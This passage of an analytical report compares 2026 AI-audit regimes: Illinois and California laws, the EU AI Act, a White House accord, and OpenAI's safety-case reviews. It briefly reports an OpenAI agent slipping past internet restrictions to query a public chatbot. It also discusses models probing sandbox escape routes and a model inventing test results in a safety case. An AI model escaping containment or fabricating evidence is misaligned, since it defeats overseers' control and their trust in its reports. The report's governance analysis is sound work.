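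The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

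The audit mainly checks whether the developer followed the safety framework it wrote for itself, and whether its internal controls work. This is close to the old MOD arrangement, in which an auditor assured the process. A developer could pass the audit with a badly wrong safety case. However, the auditor must check compliance with all of Section 10, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably read this as a duty to examine the risk assessments themselves.

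The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception could matter for AI-drafted cases. If a model invented a test result and nobody checked it, the developer might well have acted in good faith but would have trouble showing that relying on the model was reasonable. Section 10 does not require the developer to disclose that AI wrote a document, so the auditor would have to ask.

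Section 10 also gives the auditor no power to stop a release. A developer may replace a model several times between annual audits; OpenAI, for example, had been preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after GPT-6 Astra. The developer can also change its framework, including the thresholds, but it must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) criticises Illinois for having no licence, certification, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. The auditors must be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those standards come from a profession with little experience of judging whether a model is scheming.

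### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California instead began by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The company being assessed may pay the organization at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

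A company may still want an audit for its value in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The company therefore also has a reason to prefer an auditor who is likely to approve.

The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign their reports and may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company can therefore wait until the audit ends to apply, unless the law's general rule on conflicts of interest prohibits this.

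Neither of the California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, gives auditors the right to block a release. SB 813 has no rule on AI authorship, and the digest of AB 1405 does not mention one. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, although Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

Congress could go further. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national rules with independent assessments, and endorsed both California laws, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

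### The European Union: a regulator that can refuse

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can also investigate. Its AI Office may request documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, and it does not depend on the developer for a fee. It would usually use this power after a release, because the Act does not require developers to get a permit first.

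Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories report to the AI Office on each model and define in advance which levels of risk they will accept. They also have independent outsiders test the model, with exceptions such as when they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The developer appoints these evaluators and would normally pay them.

The Act requires a label on some AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. But it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, and a developer would probably claim this exemption for a published risk report. Deloitte's staff had also reviewed the AI's work.

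OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the EU rules and California's earlier law on frontier models, the most capable ones. Using one document for both saves effort, but a gap in it could carry over into what the company tells both governments.

### Voluntary auditors and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. AP reported that President Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor's objection would stop a release only if the company chose to act on it, and no law specifies what the auditor may see or who pays for the audit.

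The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The pledges give these evaluators no legal power to stop a release, but an embedded evaluator could hear about a failed test before anyone decided whether to put it in the safety case. She could also grow reluctant to embarrass people she works with every day. Her independence would be more secure if someone other than the developer paid her and she could publish without the developer's permission.

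### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training new frontier models, so that a developer would have to make its argument well before release. This partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint about the focus on release. Training can itself be dangerous. That month, an OpenAI agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mowshowitz was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

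In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of one type while it studied the behaviour of models from smaller runs. In November, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needed a safety review before it moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It names its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers. They can presumably see far more than any outsider, but they belong to the organisation whose work they review.

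Some of the evidence also comes from AI. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests containment more directly than a written argument could. But if the model in training resembles the models that test its sandbox, they may all miss the same way out at first, and only the model in training will have months to keep looking.

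On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a broader proposal from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI did not say how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A developer's own figure would then help determine when it needed a review.

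| Arrangement | Who reviews | What they may see | Who pays | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer, not by result | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside auditor, if a company hires one | Depends on the engagement | Usually the developer, not by result | No |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office and outside evaluators | Documents and the model, up to source code for the AI Office | Public funds for the AI Office, usually the developer for evaluators | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
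| White House accord and embedded evaluators | Outsiders | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Only if the company agrees |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Internal and board bodies | Internal material | OpenAI | Yes, within the company |

None of these arrangements clearly requires a developer to disclose that AI wrote its safety case. An Illinois auditor could still find out, because "all materials reasonably necessary" arguably includes earlier drafts and records of who checked them. She could also interview the engineers, trace figures she chooses herself, and ask the developer to have someone explain the argument aloud. The Act requires her to describe her methods in the audit report, so a reader in 2028 will be able to see whether she did any of this or only read the documents.
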